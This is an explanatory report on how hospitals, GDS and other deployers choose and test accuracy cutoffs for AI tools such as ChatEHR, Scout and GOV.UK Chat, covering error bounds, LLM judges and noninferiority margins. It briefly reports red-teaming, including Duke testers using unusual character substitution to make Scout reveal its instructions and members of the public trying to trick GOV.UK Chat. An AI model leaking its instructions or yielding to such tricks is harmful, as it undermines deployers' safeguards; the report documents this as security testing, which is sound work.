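One team's screen looks for infections after surgery, and a trained reviewer checks the patients it flags. The team aims for 10% of those patients to have an infection, so it accepts nine false alarms for each real case. That may be reasonable when a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm fairly quickly and a missed infection could be serious.

Testing the chat tool was harder because nobody could predict everything staff would ask. The team decided to test summaries, which earlier usage and user surveys suggested would be among the most common requests. It began a pilot with 15 users in January 2025, expanded it to about 150, and sampled their conversations from July.

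To check each summary, the team used an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output:

1. Software cut the summary and the patient's record into short overlapping passages.
2. For each passage of the summary, it found up to 200 passages of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether those passages supported every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage.
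4. The judge sorted the unsupported claims into hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradicted it.

An invented operation would be a hallucination, and a blood result of 5.0 where the record has 3.5 would be an inaccuracy. In many other studies, both would count as hallucinations. The team repeated the test on a sample of conversations after launch.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
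|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The pilot predicted the later results well, which test results often fail to do. Summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims after launch, but the number varied widely. Half had one or none, so the other half must have averaged about four. At the average rate, the roughly 7,100 summaries staff received in those twelve weeks would have contained about 16,500 unsupported claims.

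How much this matters depends on what the claims were. People who reviewed errors from the pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person, and wrong guesses about the overall plan of care. Only some of these could easily affect treatment. The judge also had instructions to rate the harm each summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues report only the number of errors.

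The method checks whether the record supports the summary but not whether the summary leaves out something important, so a summary that omitted a drug allergy could get a perfect score. In the separate benchmark built from Stanford's notes, omissions were a much bigger problem than invented facts. The judge can also be wrong in either direction. For instance, it may count a true statement as a hallucination if the search step misses the right passage in a very long record. Summaries made up only about 30% of the answers, so the error rate doesn't cover most of what staff used the tool for.

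The biggest gap may be that Stanford didn't measure how many mistakes doctors make when they summarise notes themselves, such as when a tired doctor has five minutes to cover ten years of notes. Without that comparison, Stanford's figures can't show whether patients were safer with ChatEHR or without it.

### Why Stanford went ahead

The team presented the pilot's findings in August 2025 to Stanford's executives, who approved a launch across the organisation. On 9 September, ChatEHR became available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, such as nurse practitioners.

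Shah and colleagues don't say that 2.49 unsupported claims per summary was acceptable, or why it would be. They base their case for the tool on training, checking by users, monitoring and benefits. Users first had to watch a video that explained the features and stressed that they must verify output before using it in a decision. Of 114 people who gave feedback on the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. After launch, the team tracked response times, failures, common tasks, users' ratings and the quality of summaries.

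One pilot user described a biopsy that pathologists couldn't identify after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the patient's record, which helped the pathologists reach a definite answer. An error rate wouldn't capture the value of that help, but one success doesn't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

The estimate of time saved is weaker. The team valued the chat tool at about $2.2 million a year by assuming, without measuring, that each of some 300 daily questions saves a clinician ten minutes. Clinicians will save less than that if they check each answer against the record, as instructed in the video, but skipping the check removes the hospital's main protection against errors.

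Checking ChatEHR's statements was also harder because it didn't link each one to its place in the record, although the team planned to add this. The team warned that staff may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommended tracking how often they open the source documents. User ratings can't replace this tracking, since only about 5% of users gave any.

The executives may still have made the right decision, since some doctors would otherwise have skimmed long records or missed them. But the published account doesn't show what error rate would have led the executives to refuse.

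### Duke's Scout

Duke University Health System in North Carolina built a similar tool, Scout, and tested it against ordinary practice. Scout answers questions about one patient's record and cites a source for each claim. Users can click the citation to see the original note or result. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke moved from a trial to full use.

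The trial ran from September to December 2025 in seven specialties. Clinicians did tasks both with and without Scout, in random order, and evaluators judged the results without knowing which ones involved Scout. With Scout, tasks took 37.6% less time and the work was more complete. The work also met criteria for accuracy, completeness and relevance that the researchers had set before the trial.

These were noninferiority criteria, which compare a new method with normal practice instead of setting a fixed error rate. A hospital that uses them doesn't need to know the ideal error rate. It must decide, before seeing the results, how much worse than normal practice the new method could be and still be acceptable, then test whether the results rule out anything worse. Suppose it will accept accuracy up to 5 percentage points below normal practice (an invented figure). If the trial finds Scout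 1 point worse, with a plausible range from 3 points worse to 1 point better, Scout passes. If the range extends to 7 points worse, Scout fails, even though the average difference is still 1 point.

Duke's researchers also read 187 of Scout's claims and found nothing fabricated, but a sample of that size can't rule out a fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, if a typical answer contained ten claims, about one answer in seven would include a fabrication. These results also don't show that Scout is better than ChatEHR, because Duke's reviewers looked for fabricated content in a small sample, while Stanford's judge also counted facts that the summary had got wrong.

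Duke then reviewed Scout's security from January to April 2026. Testers tried and failed to extract one patient's data while using another patient's record. They found that substituting characters in an unusual way could make Scout reveal more of its instructions than intended, and that the hospital needed a way to verify its logs independently. The team fixed these and other problems before the wider launch. Duke's security office approved Scout on 3 April, and its compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms confirmed the decision on 27 April. On 9 July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. Users first had to take a course of about 11 minutes.

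These stages overlapped. A limited launch began in September 2025, while the trial was still running, and the number of users kept growing during the security review. These early users had given written consent as part of a research study, but they were asking about real patients' records. By the end of 2025, 213 of them had submitted 6,641 tasks.

Duke also changed Scout after the trial. In May 2026, Scout searched the patient's entire record in almost a third of tasks. By July, Duke had replaced that option with a two-year limit. This made each task cheaper, but a doctor asking about past operations could now get an answer that omits one from 2019. Yeh and colleagues studied how people used Scout and didn't repeat the accuracy tests, so the trial can't show whether omissions became more common.

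### GOV.UK Chat

Stanford and Duke gave their tools to trained clinicians. GDS had to decide whether GOV.UK Chat was good enough for anybody with a phone. It built the first prototype in July 2023 and judged later versions on six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps to the GOV.UK pages that the search found
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly
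- **Factual accuracy:** every fact is correct according to GOV.UK
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details
- **Reliability:** the system performs consistently
- **Reputational safety:** the system is unlikely to produce inappropriate or inaccurate content

An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If someone in Scotland asks about a grant and the search finds a page about England, the answer may be fully supported by that page but wrong for that person.

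GDS used an LLM judge to compare each new version's answers with reference answers. Content designers and subject experts from several departments also read conversations and graded answers. In the first public pilot, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and GDS scored 1,084 of the answers by hand. In the second, 641 people used the assistant in the GOV.UK app for four weeks, and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions.

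The accuracy score that rose from 76% to 90% counts only answers that met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. The remaining 10% is hard to interpret because GDS doesn't report how many of those answers contained errors and how many only left something out. An answer that omits a helpful link counts the same as one that wrongly tells somebody they can't claim a benefit.

In the web pilot, the assistant couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, so GDS had it ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. A wrong answer is more worrying than no answer, because the person who gets it may not know to look elsewhere.

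GDS also measured speed and satisfaction in the pilots. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, which GDS accepted because it prioritized accuracy. Users were happier with faster answers, and GDS is considering showing the start of each answer while the model writes the rest. This would require redesigning some safeguards, since one checks the finished answer before the user sees it. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but these percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 45 responses.

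GDS also worked with the government's AI Security Institute and Incubator for Artificial Intelligence to red-team the assistant, which means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts by members of the public to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against the tricks ordinary users try, but weaker evidence that they would stop skilled attackers. The count would also miss any attack that succeeded without anybody noticing.

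### How GDS decided to launch

GDS released GOV.UK Chat to the app's users on 26 March 2026 without publicising it. This let staff watch how people used it and check that the safeguards worked before many people knew it existed. More than 7,800 people tried it over the next seven weeks. Its performance matched that in the recent pilot, and GDS officially launched it on 14 May.

The quiet release was a sensible precaution, because a fault would have affected far fewer people than after a national announcement. But GDS hasn't said which results from those seven weeks would have made it delay the launch or withdraw the product.

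Its posts about the pilots, the engineering and the launch also don't give an accuracy cutoff that it set in advance. They do describe a rule for improving the product: each new version should get better on at least one of the six criteria without getting worse on any other. This is a good way to choose between versions, but it can't determine when to launch, because a product that improved from 40% to 50% would satisfy the rule, and so would one that improved from 98% to 99%.

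GDS gave more general reasons for its decision. It said that the pilots had given it confidence, that users reported saving time, and that the assistant's accuracy was in line with unnamed "industry benchmarks". It also pointed out that the app warns users about mistakes and links to the original guidance. These are reasonable arguments for launching a product that explains published rules and is designed not to give personal advice. They would be harder to accept if the product decided who got a benefit.

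### Deciding by popularity, and deciding by a number

Other deployers have relied more on whether staff liked the tool. One European university hospital opened its assistant to everyone after a one-month pilot in which feedback was positive and 64% of the group used it every day. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that users sent less feedback after the expansion than during the pilot, and the researchers concluded that hospitals also need automatic monitoring. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a hospital's internal medicine division that tried ChatGPT Enterprise for two months and evaluated the pilot with anonymous surveys. Such surveys, like users' ratings, miss errors that doctors haven't noticed.

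Ontario set a pass mark for an AI scribe vendor's total score, but not for accuracy. Of these deployers, only Duke is known to have set conditions for accuracy before seeing the results. Its conditions allowed accuracy to fall below that of current practice by no more than a set amount. Duke could do this because it ran a randomised trial, which most hospitals and charities can't afford for every product they consider.

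Stanford, Duke and GDS also had an advantage over most deployers because they had built their own products on top of general models. They could read the conversations, change the instructions and test again, whereas a hospital that buys a finished product may need the vendor's permission to do any of this. But all three were judging their own work, and each published account comes from people who helped build the product.

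| Service | Measure | Result | Cutoff set in advance | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ChatEHR | Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 in the pilot, 2.33 after launch | None stated | Stanford's executives |
| Stanford's shift summaries for nurses | Share of drafts that were usable | One in eight, so the team judged that it needed major changes | None stated | The project team |
| Duke's Scout | Accuracy, completeness and relevance, compared with working without it | Met the criteria on all three, and was more complete | Yes, noninferiority criteria | Duke's security and compliance offices and its algorithm oversight committee |
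| GOV.UK Chat | Share of answers that met all GOV.UK content standards | 90% | None stated in GDS's posts | GDS |
| Ontario's approved AI scribes | Marks for accurate notes in two simulated consultations | Average of 12 out of 20 | 70% of total marks, but no minimum for accuracy | Supply Ontario |

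## Where can a cutoff come from?

A hospital or charity that wants to set an accuracy cutoff in advance, as Duke did, needs a number, and it could get one from any of five places:

- a convention or round number that others already use
- the performance of its current staff
- the costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act
- a matrix of severity and likelihood
- the lowest error rate it can demonstrate with the cases it can afford to test

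Real cutoffs often mix several of these, as in the case of a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

### The goals for an eye-screening device

IDx-DR, which detects retinal damage from diabetes, is not a general AI model, but its makers had to choose cutoffs in advance and publish them. The damage can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

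*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people at ten clinics, with goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The paper says the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". The FDA's summary of its decision, reposted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same reason in almost the same words. Neither document explains why the regulator wanted 85% rather than 80% or 90%.

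The number of patients the team could recruit affected how demanding the test could be. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower, both below the goals. The team wanted at least an 85% chance of success if the device's true performance matched the goals, and calculated that this would take 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. Ruling out a sensitivity of 80% instead of 75% would have taken more than 500 people with the disease.

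The device found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, with a plausible range (a 95% confidence interval) of 81.8% to 91.2%. That rules out 75%, but the true figure could still be 84%, which is below the 85% goal. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the device exceeded this goal, which is true of the estimate, but a clinic that took this to mean "at least 85%" would be claiming more than the trial showed. The specificity result was stronger because its whole range, 88.3% to 92.7%, was above the specificity goal.

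Other researchers then borrowed the numbers. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* says the FDA "mandated" cutoffs of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for this kind of AI, and uses them to calculate its sample size. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* takes 75% and 77.5% from the same trial, calls them the FDA's benchmark, and applies them to a system that screens for a range of retinal problems. The two studies attribute different standards to the FDA, ten points apart on sensitivity. Missing a case also does more harm in some eye diseases than in others, so a cutoff chosen for one may be wrong for another.

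The FDA doesn't seem to have held every later device to the original goals. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report that a trial of a competing product had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. They criticise earlier devices for falling below a "meaningful threshold of 90%", which they don't derive. Their own device had a specificity of 89% in one of their three studies.

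A conventional cutoff lets buyers compare products, and it stops a deployer from seeing the results and then setting a cutoff just below them. But the deployer should find out what the number was for. A council could easily adopt 90% accuracy as its standard because GOV.UK Chat scored 90%, even though GDS published that figure as a result, not a requirement.

### What current staff achieve

A cutoff based on how well current staff perform at least relates to the deployer's own service. In diabetic eye screening, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. A device that finds 85% would outperform the ophthalmologists in all three studies, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations.

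The comparison is less clear for AI scribes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions or ways of producing the note. Their best versions did better than the human-written notes in earlier research they cite, which had an average of one error and four omissions each.

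In one experiment, notes written by the company's own clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes but fewer omissions. A hospital that requires a scribe to be "as good as our doctors" would have to say which kind of error it means. It should also measure its own doctors, because the clinicians in the experiment wrote from transcripts, which is different from writing a note after a busy clinic.

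Few deployers could show that a model is exactly as good as staff, so they need a noninferiority margin like Duke's, meaning the largest shortfall they would accept. A smaller margin takes more cases to test. Suppose staff and the model each get 90% of cases right. To have an 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than 5 percentage points worse, a deployer needs about 570 cases handled by staff and another 570 handled by the model. A 2-point margin requires about 3,500 of each. A deployer may therefore choose 5 points because that is the test it can manage, and describe the choice as a clinical judgement.

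Margins can also add up. If a hospital compares each new version with the previous one and allows a 5-point drop each time, three updates could leave the model 15 points below the original staff results even though every version passed. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each version with those original results.

Treating staff as the standard has a further problem. If one doctor habitually forgets to record allergies, the damage is limited to that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice. An AI scribe with the same fault could repeat it in every clinic on the same day. Even if a model's average error rate matches that of staff, it can therefore do more harm in the worst case, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

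### The costs of the two kinds of error

When a system flags cases for action, a deployer can calculate a cutoff from what mistakes cost. The method comes from a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the four possible results, each with a value, or utility:

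| | Patient has the disease | Patient doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U₁ | U₂ |
| Doctor doesn't treat | U₃ | U₄ |

The expected value of treating is *p*U₁ + (1 − *p*)U₂, and the expected value of not treating is *p*U₃ + (1 − *p*)U₄. Treating is better when

*p*(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − *p*)(U₄ − U₂).

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of treating someone who needs it, *B*. The difference U₄ − U₂ is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, *H*. Substituting these gives *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, and rearranging gives the rule:

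act when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), which makes it clearer that only the ratio matters. A deployer doesn't have to assign a value to either outcome if it can say how many times worse one is than the other. The formula also matches how doctors behave. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

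Here is an example with invented figures. A debt charity uses a model to estimate the probability that an email concerns an imminent court deadline, and an adviser reads flagged emails immediately. A needless interruption costs the adviser 10 minutes. Catching a real deadline saves an average of 240 minutes of work on the consequences of missing it. The threshold is

10 / (10 + 240) = 4%.

If an email has a 10% chance of involving a deadline, the expected saving is 24 minutes and the expected waste is 9 minutes, so the adviser should read it now. If the chance is 1%, the expected saving is 2.4 minutes and the expected waste is 9.9 minutes, so the email can wait.

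The same costs can help the charity decide whether to adopt the model at all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails involve a deadline, and the model flags 45 of these and 95 others.

| Policy | Minutes saved | Minutes wasted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no emails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag every email | 12,000 | 9,500 | 2,500 |
| Use the model | 10,800 | 950 | 9,850 |

Flagging with the model beats flagging nothing whenever the model's positive predictive value is above the 4% threshold, and here it is 32%. The model also has to beat flagging everything, and with the charity's figures it does so comfortably. But those figures count only advisers' time, and a client who misses a deadline might lose their home. If the charity valued each caught deadline at more than 1,710 minutes, or about 28 hours, reading every email immediately would be better than using the model, because the five deadlines the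 model misses would outweigh the time it saves.

The main objection to this method is that people disagree about the weights. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts, and that individual clinicians and patients weigh the risks differently. Many teams instead say only which error is worse, not how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed case. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* used settings designed to catch 99% of eye disease, because missed cases are generally considered worse than false alarms, and repeated the analysis at 95% and 99.5%.

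A target implies weights even if nobody has chosen them explicitly. Stanford's infection screen aims for one real infection in every ten flagged patients, which makes sense only if finding one infection is worth at least nine needless reviews. Staff who would struggle to choose a value for *B* may find it easier to judge whether nine needless reviews are too many for each infection found.

The formula also needs probabilities that match how often the event happens. If a model gives a 4% probability of a deadline for cases that involve one 15% of the time, the charity will leave urgent emails in the queue. The formula works best for a yes-or-no action. A scribe's note contains dozens of statements, some trivial and some dangerous, so there is no single *H* or *B* to put in.

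### Severity and likelihood

A matrix is meant to deal with that variety, but the NHS one doesn't specify which error rates belong in which likelihood category, so safety teams have to decide. Asgari and colleagues wrote their own rule, which rates an error's likelihood as very low if it occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, medium if it occurs in 10% to 60%, and very high if it occurs in more than 90%.

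Those bands give strange results when applied to the NHS matrix. An error that could kill one patient becomes unacceptable only at high likelihood, which here means about 60% of notes. If the team decides the error could kill several patients, it becomes unacceptable at low likelihood, or roughly 1% of notes.

The bands were more reasonable in the study, which compared versions of a scribe on 25 notes at a time. One error in 25 notes is 4%, so finer categories would have made no difference. A hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day needs much finer ones. It could define them by how often staff would meet the error, such as once a day, once a month or once a year. Once a year is about one note in 365,000, and testing before launch can't demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low.

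### What a clean test proves

Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still consistent with the result, which is called the 95% upper bound:

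*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

Ontario tested each scribe on only two recordings, so a scribe that made no errors in either note could still make errors in three-quarters of its later notes. In Asgari and colleagues' study, changing a scribe's instructions reduced its major omissions from 61 to none. But the revised version wrote only 25 notes, so major omissions could still occur in up to 11% of its notes.

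If the test finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a deployer that wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. The deployer should decide before testing how many failures it will allow, because these formulas don't apply if a team finds a failure in case 2,900 and then keeps testing until the numbers look better.

A test that allows no errors is also hard for a good product to pass. A scribe that makes a dangerous error in 1 note in 3,000 is three times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 notes without such an error. To pass reliably, a product has to be much better than the limit. One that makes a dangerous error in 1 note in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time.

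All of this assumes that the tests are independent. A hospital learns less from a hundred questions about one patient's record than from one question about each of a hundred patients, because the same confusing entry may cause several errors. The FDA's rules for eye-screening software require manufacturers to justify treating several samples from one patient as independent, and to give a confidence interval for every result. The same caution applies to the scribe study, whose 450 notes came from far fewer consultations because the researchers reused transcripts to compare versions.

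### Sentences, notes and patients

The most widely quoted result from Asgari and colleagues is that 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) contained a hallucination, which matches the VA inspectors' figure of 1.5%. The share of notes affected is higher because a note has many sentences.

If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of *k*-sentence notes with at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)ᵏ.

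| Length of note | Notes with any hallucination | Notes with a major one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 14% | 6% |
| 29 sentences, the study's average | 35% | 17% |
| 50 sentences | 52% | 28% |

Doctors judged 84 of the 191 hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's care. The real shares of affected notes are probably lower than the table suggests, because hallucinations tend to cluster, as they clearly did in this study. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before it wrote the note, and those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The researchers rejected that version. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad versions of the scribe, along with a set of clinicians' notes, rather than the error rate of any product a hospital could buy. It also describes a version of GPT-4 that is now very old.

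Omissions need a similar conversion. The study's omission rate of 3.45% is a share of the sentences in the consultations, which are much longer than the notes and include small talk. Doctors judged 17% of the omissions major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations, and the paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true per error, but the 450 notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so major omissions were more than three times as common in patients' notes.

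Eye screening has the same problem with units. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a specificity of 88.4% when it counts eyes and 82.2% when it counts people, presumably because a healthy person has two eyes, either of which could set off a false alarm. The reference standard matters even more. The system's sensitivity was 97.3% against one standard and 79.6% against another, although the same reading centre produced both, so it would meet an 85% sensitivity cutoff only against the first.

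A deployer should therefore write the unit and the reference standard into the cutoff. A vendor and a hospital could measure "under 1% hallucinations" differently. They would both measure it in the same way if the cutoff were "fewer than 1 in 100 notes contains a major hallucination, as judged by two doctors who have the recording."

### When a language model does the marking

Asgari and colleagues paid volunteer doctors £5 for each note they checked. Two doctors read every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Checking 3,000 notes this way would cost £30,000, not counting the senior clinician's time, so many teams use an LLM judge instead.

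*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used a language model as a judge. Where researchers compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) warns that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from models like themselves.

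Even a good judge can badly distort a low error rate. If 150 of 10,000 sentences (1.5%) are hallucinations, a judge that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences will flag 135 hallucinations and 197 correct sentences. The reported rate would be 3.3%, more than double the true rate, so a product that should pass a 2% cutoff would fail.

The deployer can correct for this if it knows how often the judge makes each mistake:

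true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the share of real hallucinations that the judge catches and *f* is the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags. With *s* = 90% and *f* = 2%, a reported rate of 3.3% becomes 1.5% again. But the answer is very sensitive to *f*. If *f* were 1.5%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, and if *f* were 3%, it would be 0.4%. Doctors could check the judge on 1,000 correct sentences and still not know which of these was right.

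Having people check everything the judge flags is usually better. In the example, that means reading 332 sentences instead of 10,000, and it removes the false alarms. The 15 hallucinations the judge missed remain and are hard to find by sampling, because 500 unflagged sentences would contain fewer than one on average. A team can instead insert known errors into some notes and count how many the judge catches, although real errors may be subtler than invented ones.

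A test with no flagged errors is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some. If the judge catches only half of dangerous errors, 3,000 notes without a flag show a rate below about 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the judge misses errors at random, but Li and colleagues caution that a judge may fail in the same ways as the model it grades. If both models treat two different medicines as the same one, the judge will miss that mistake every time, however many notes are tested.

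### One limit or several?

A cutoff for the overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most. A new version of an AI scribe might halve its minor errors and double its major ones, and its overall error rate could still fall.

The average can also hide a group for whom the product works badly. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients speak fluent English, and the scribe makes a serious error in 2% of their notes and in 20% of the other patients' notes. The overall rate is 3.8%, so the scribe would pass a 5% cutoff, even though patients who don't speak fluent English face ten times the risk.

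The usual answer is to set separate limits by severity and by group. In the eye-screening trial, IDx-DR found 87% of all the disease it was looking for, but 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight. Most of what it missed was less urgent, so the overall figure made the device look less safe than it was. It also found all 16 cases of the most advanced form, but by the formula for a test with no misses, 16 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 17%.

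The results by group were much weaker. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 people they analysed were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of those 12 would have had it, which is too few to show that the device works equally well for Asian patients.

A hospital might set limits like these for a scribe. The numbers are invented, but the sample sizes follow from the calculations above.

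| Type of error | Limit | Origin of the limit | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, dose or allergy | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 notes | Severity | About 3,000 notes with none |
| Other errors that could change care | At most 2 percentage points more notes affected than when doctors write them | Current staff | About 3,500 notes by the scribe and 3,500 by doctors, if a tenth of doctors' notes have such an error |
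| Minor errors | No more than one per note on average | Convention | A few dozen notes |

A hospital that wants to check the drug limit separately for five groups of patients needs 15,000 notes. Separate tests also make a good product more likely to fail by bad luck. A scribe with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the test for one group 74% of the time, but would pass all five only 22% of the time. Hospitals could pool their test cases to get larger samples, which would let them allow a few failures without loosening the limit.

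A small clinic can't do this on its own. It can still test the groups it sees most often and record which limits it couldn't check. It can also avoid using the scribe where it can't test for errors, for instance by taking the drug list straight from the prescribing system.

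## What would a model have to show before a helpline could rely on it?

A helpline may get only one conversation with an anonymous caller, so it often can't correct a model's mistake the way a doctor can correct an AI scribe's note the next day. How much this matters depends on what the model does. It could play callers for trainees, review finished calls, decide whom counsellors answer first, or reply to people in distress.

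Some American helplines adopted the less risky uses before general models were common. Crisis Text Line uses machine learning to move texters who seem at highest risk to the front of its queue. In 2021 the Trevor Project, which serves LGBTQ young people, introduced a simulated caller for trainees to practise on, and ruled out letting AI replace a counsellor or talk to a person in crisis. Other helplines may set different limits, and a local centre that belongs to a network should ask what the network allows.

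### Practice callers and call reviews

Trainees can learn the wrong lesson from a simulated caller, even though it can't directly harm a real one. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play people at four levels of suicide risk, then asked clinicians to judge the risk from the conversations. The clinicians chose a different level from the one in the model's instructions in 59 of 208 ratings, and 53 of those 59 were lower. If a trainee practised on such a caller, a supervisor might mark her down for missing signs the caller never showed. A helpline should have experienced counsellors check the simulated callers first. It should then test whether trainees who practise on them do better in an assessed role-play with a person.

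Using a model to review calls is also fairly safe if it only chooses which ones a supervisor listens to. Supervisors usually have time for only a small share of calls, so the service is no worse off if the model misses a bad one, as long as supervisors also keep listening to a random sample.

Letting the model do the grading is riskier. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how three language models judged 3,000 items from conversations with AI. In 93.2% of items, all three agreed on whether a crisis was present, but they agreed much less on how well the reply had handled it. Claude still flagged 16.2% of items as crises while GPT-5 flagged 10.7%, so using Claude instead of GPT-5 could give a supervisor about 50% more items to review.

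*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports that a Llama model acting as judge called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. The judge gave identical verdicts on three repeated runs, so repeating the test would not have exposed the problem. These were chatbot replies, but a model could misjudge a counsellor's replies in the same way. It seems better to have the model look for facts and leave the grading to a supervisor.

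### Recognising who is at risk

To rank a queue, a model has to recognise which people are in most danger. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 language models with trained operators at a hotline in Hangzhou, China. The researchers matched 270 high-risk calls from 2023 with 270 other calls. The models read all the transcripts, and two operators each read half.

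The researchers scored both with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV).

| Task | Best model's F1 | Operators' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the caller was at high risk | 0.907 | 0.897 |
| Finding a suicide plan | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Finding suicidal thoughts | 0.880 | 0.910 |
| Recognising depression | 0.709 | 0.729 |

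The models and the operators look about equal, but a different model came first on each task, and the researchers could identify the winners only after seeing the scores. The operators also lacked the caller's tone of voice, which they would normally hear.

The models had more information than they would have when ranking people in a queue. They were given transcripts of calls that lasted 33 minutes on average. Operators at this hotline assess suicide risk during the call, so the transcripts probably contain callers' answers to the operators' questions. A model that ranks people before anyone has spoken to them might have only one text message.

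F1 also depends on how common high-risk calls are. They made up half of the test but only about 1.3% of the 21,527 calls the hotline received that year, counting silent, nuisance and repeat calls. A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90.7% would have an F1 of 0.907 if half the calls were high-risk, but 0.16 if 1% were.

Deng and colleagues trained a very small open model on 520 of the hotline's calls from the previous year, and its F1 score for judging risk rose from 0.720 to 0.886. A small helpline could run a model of that size on its own computers without sending callers' words to a vendor.

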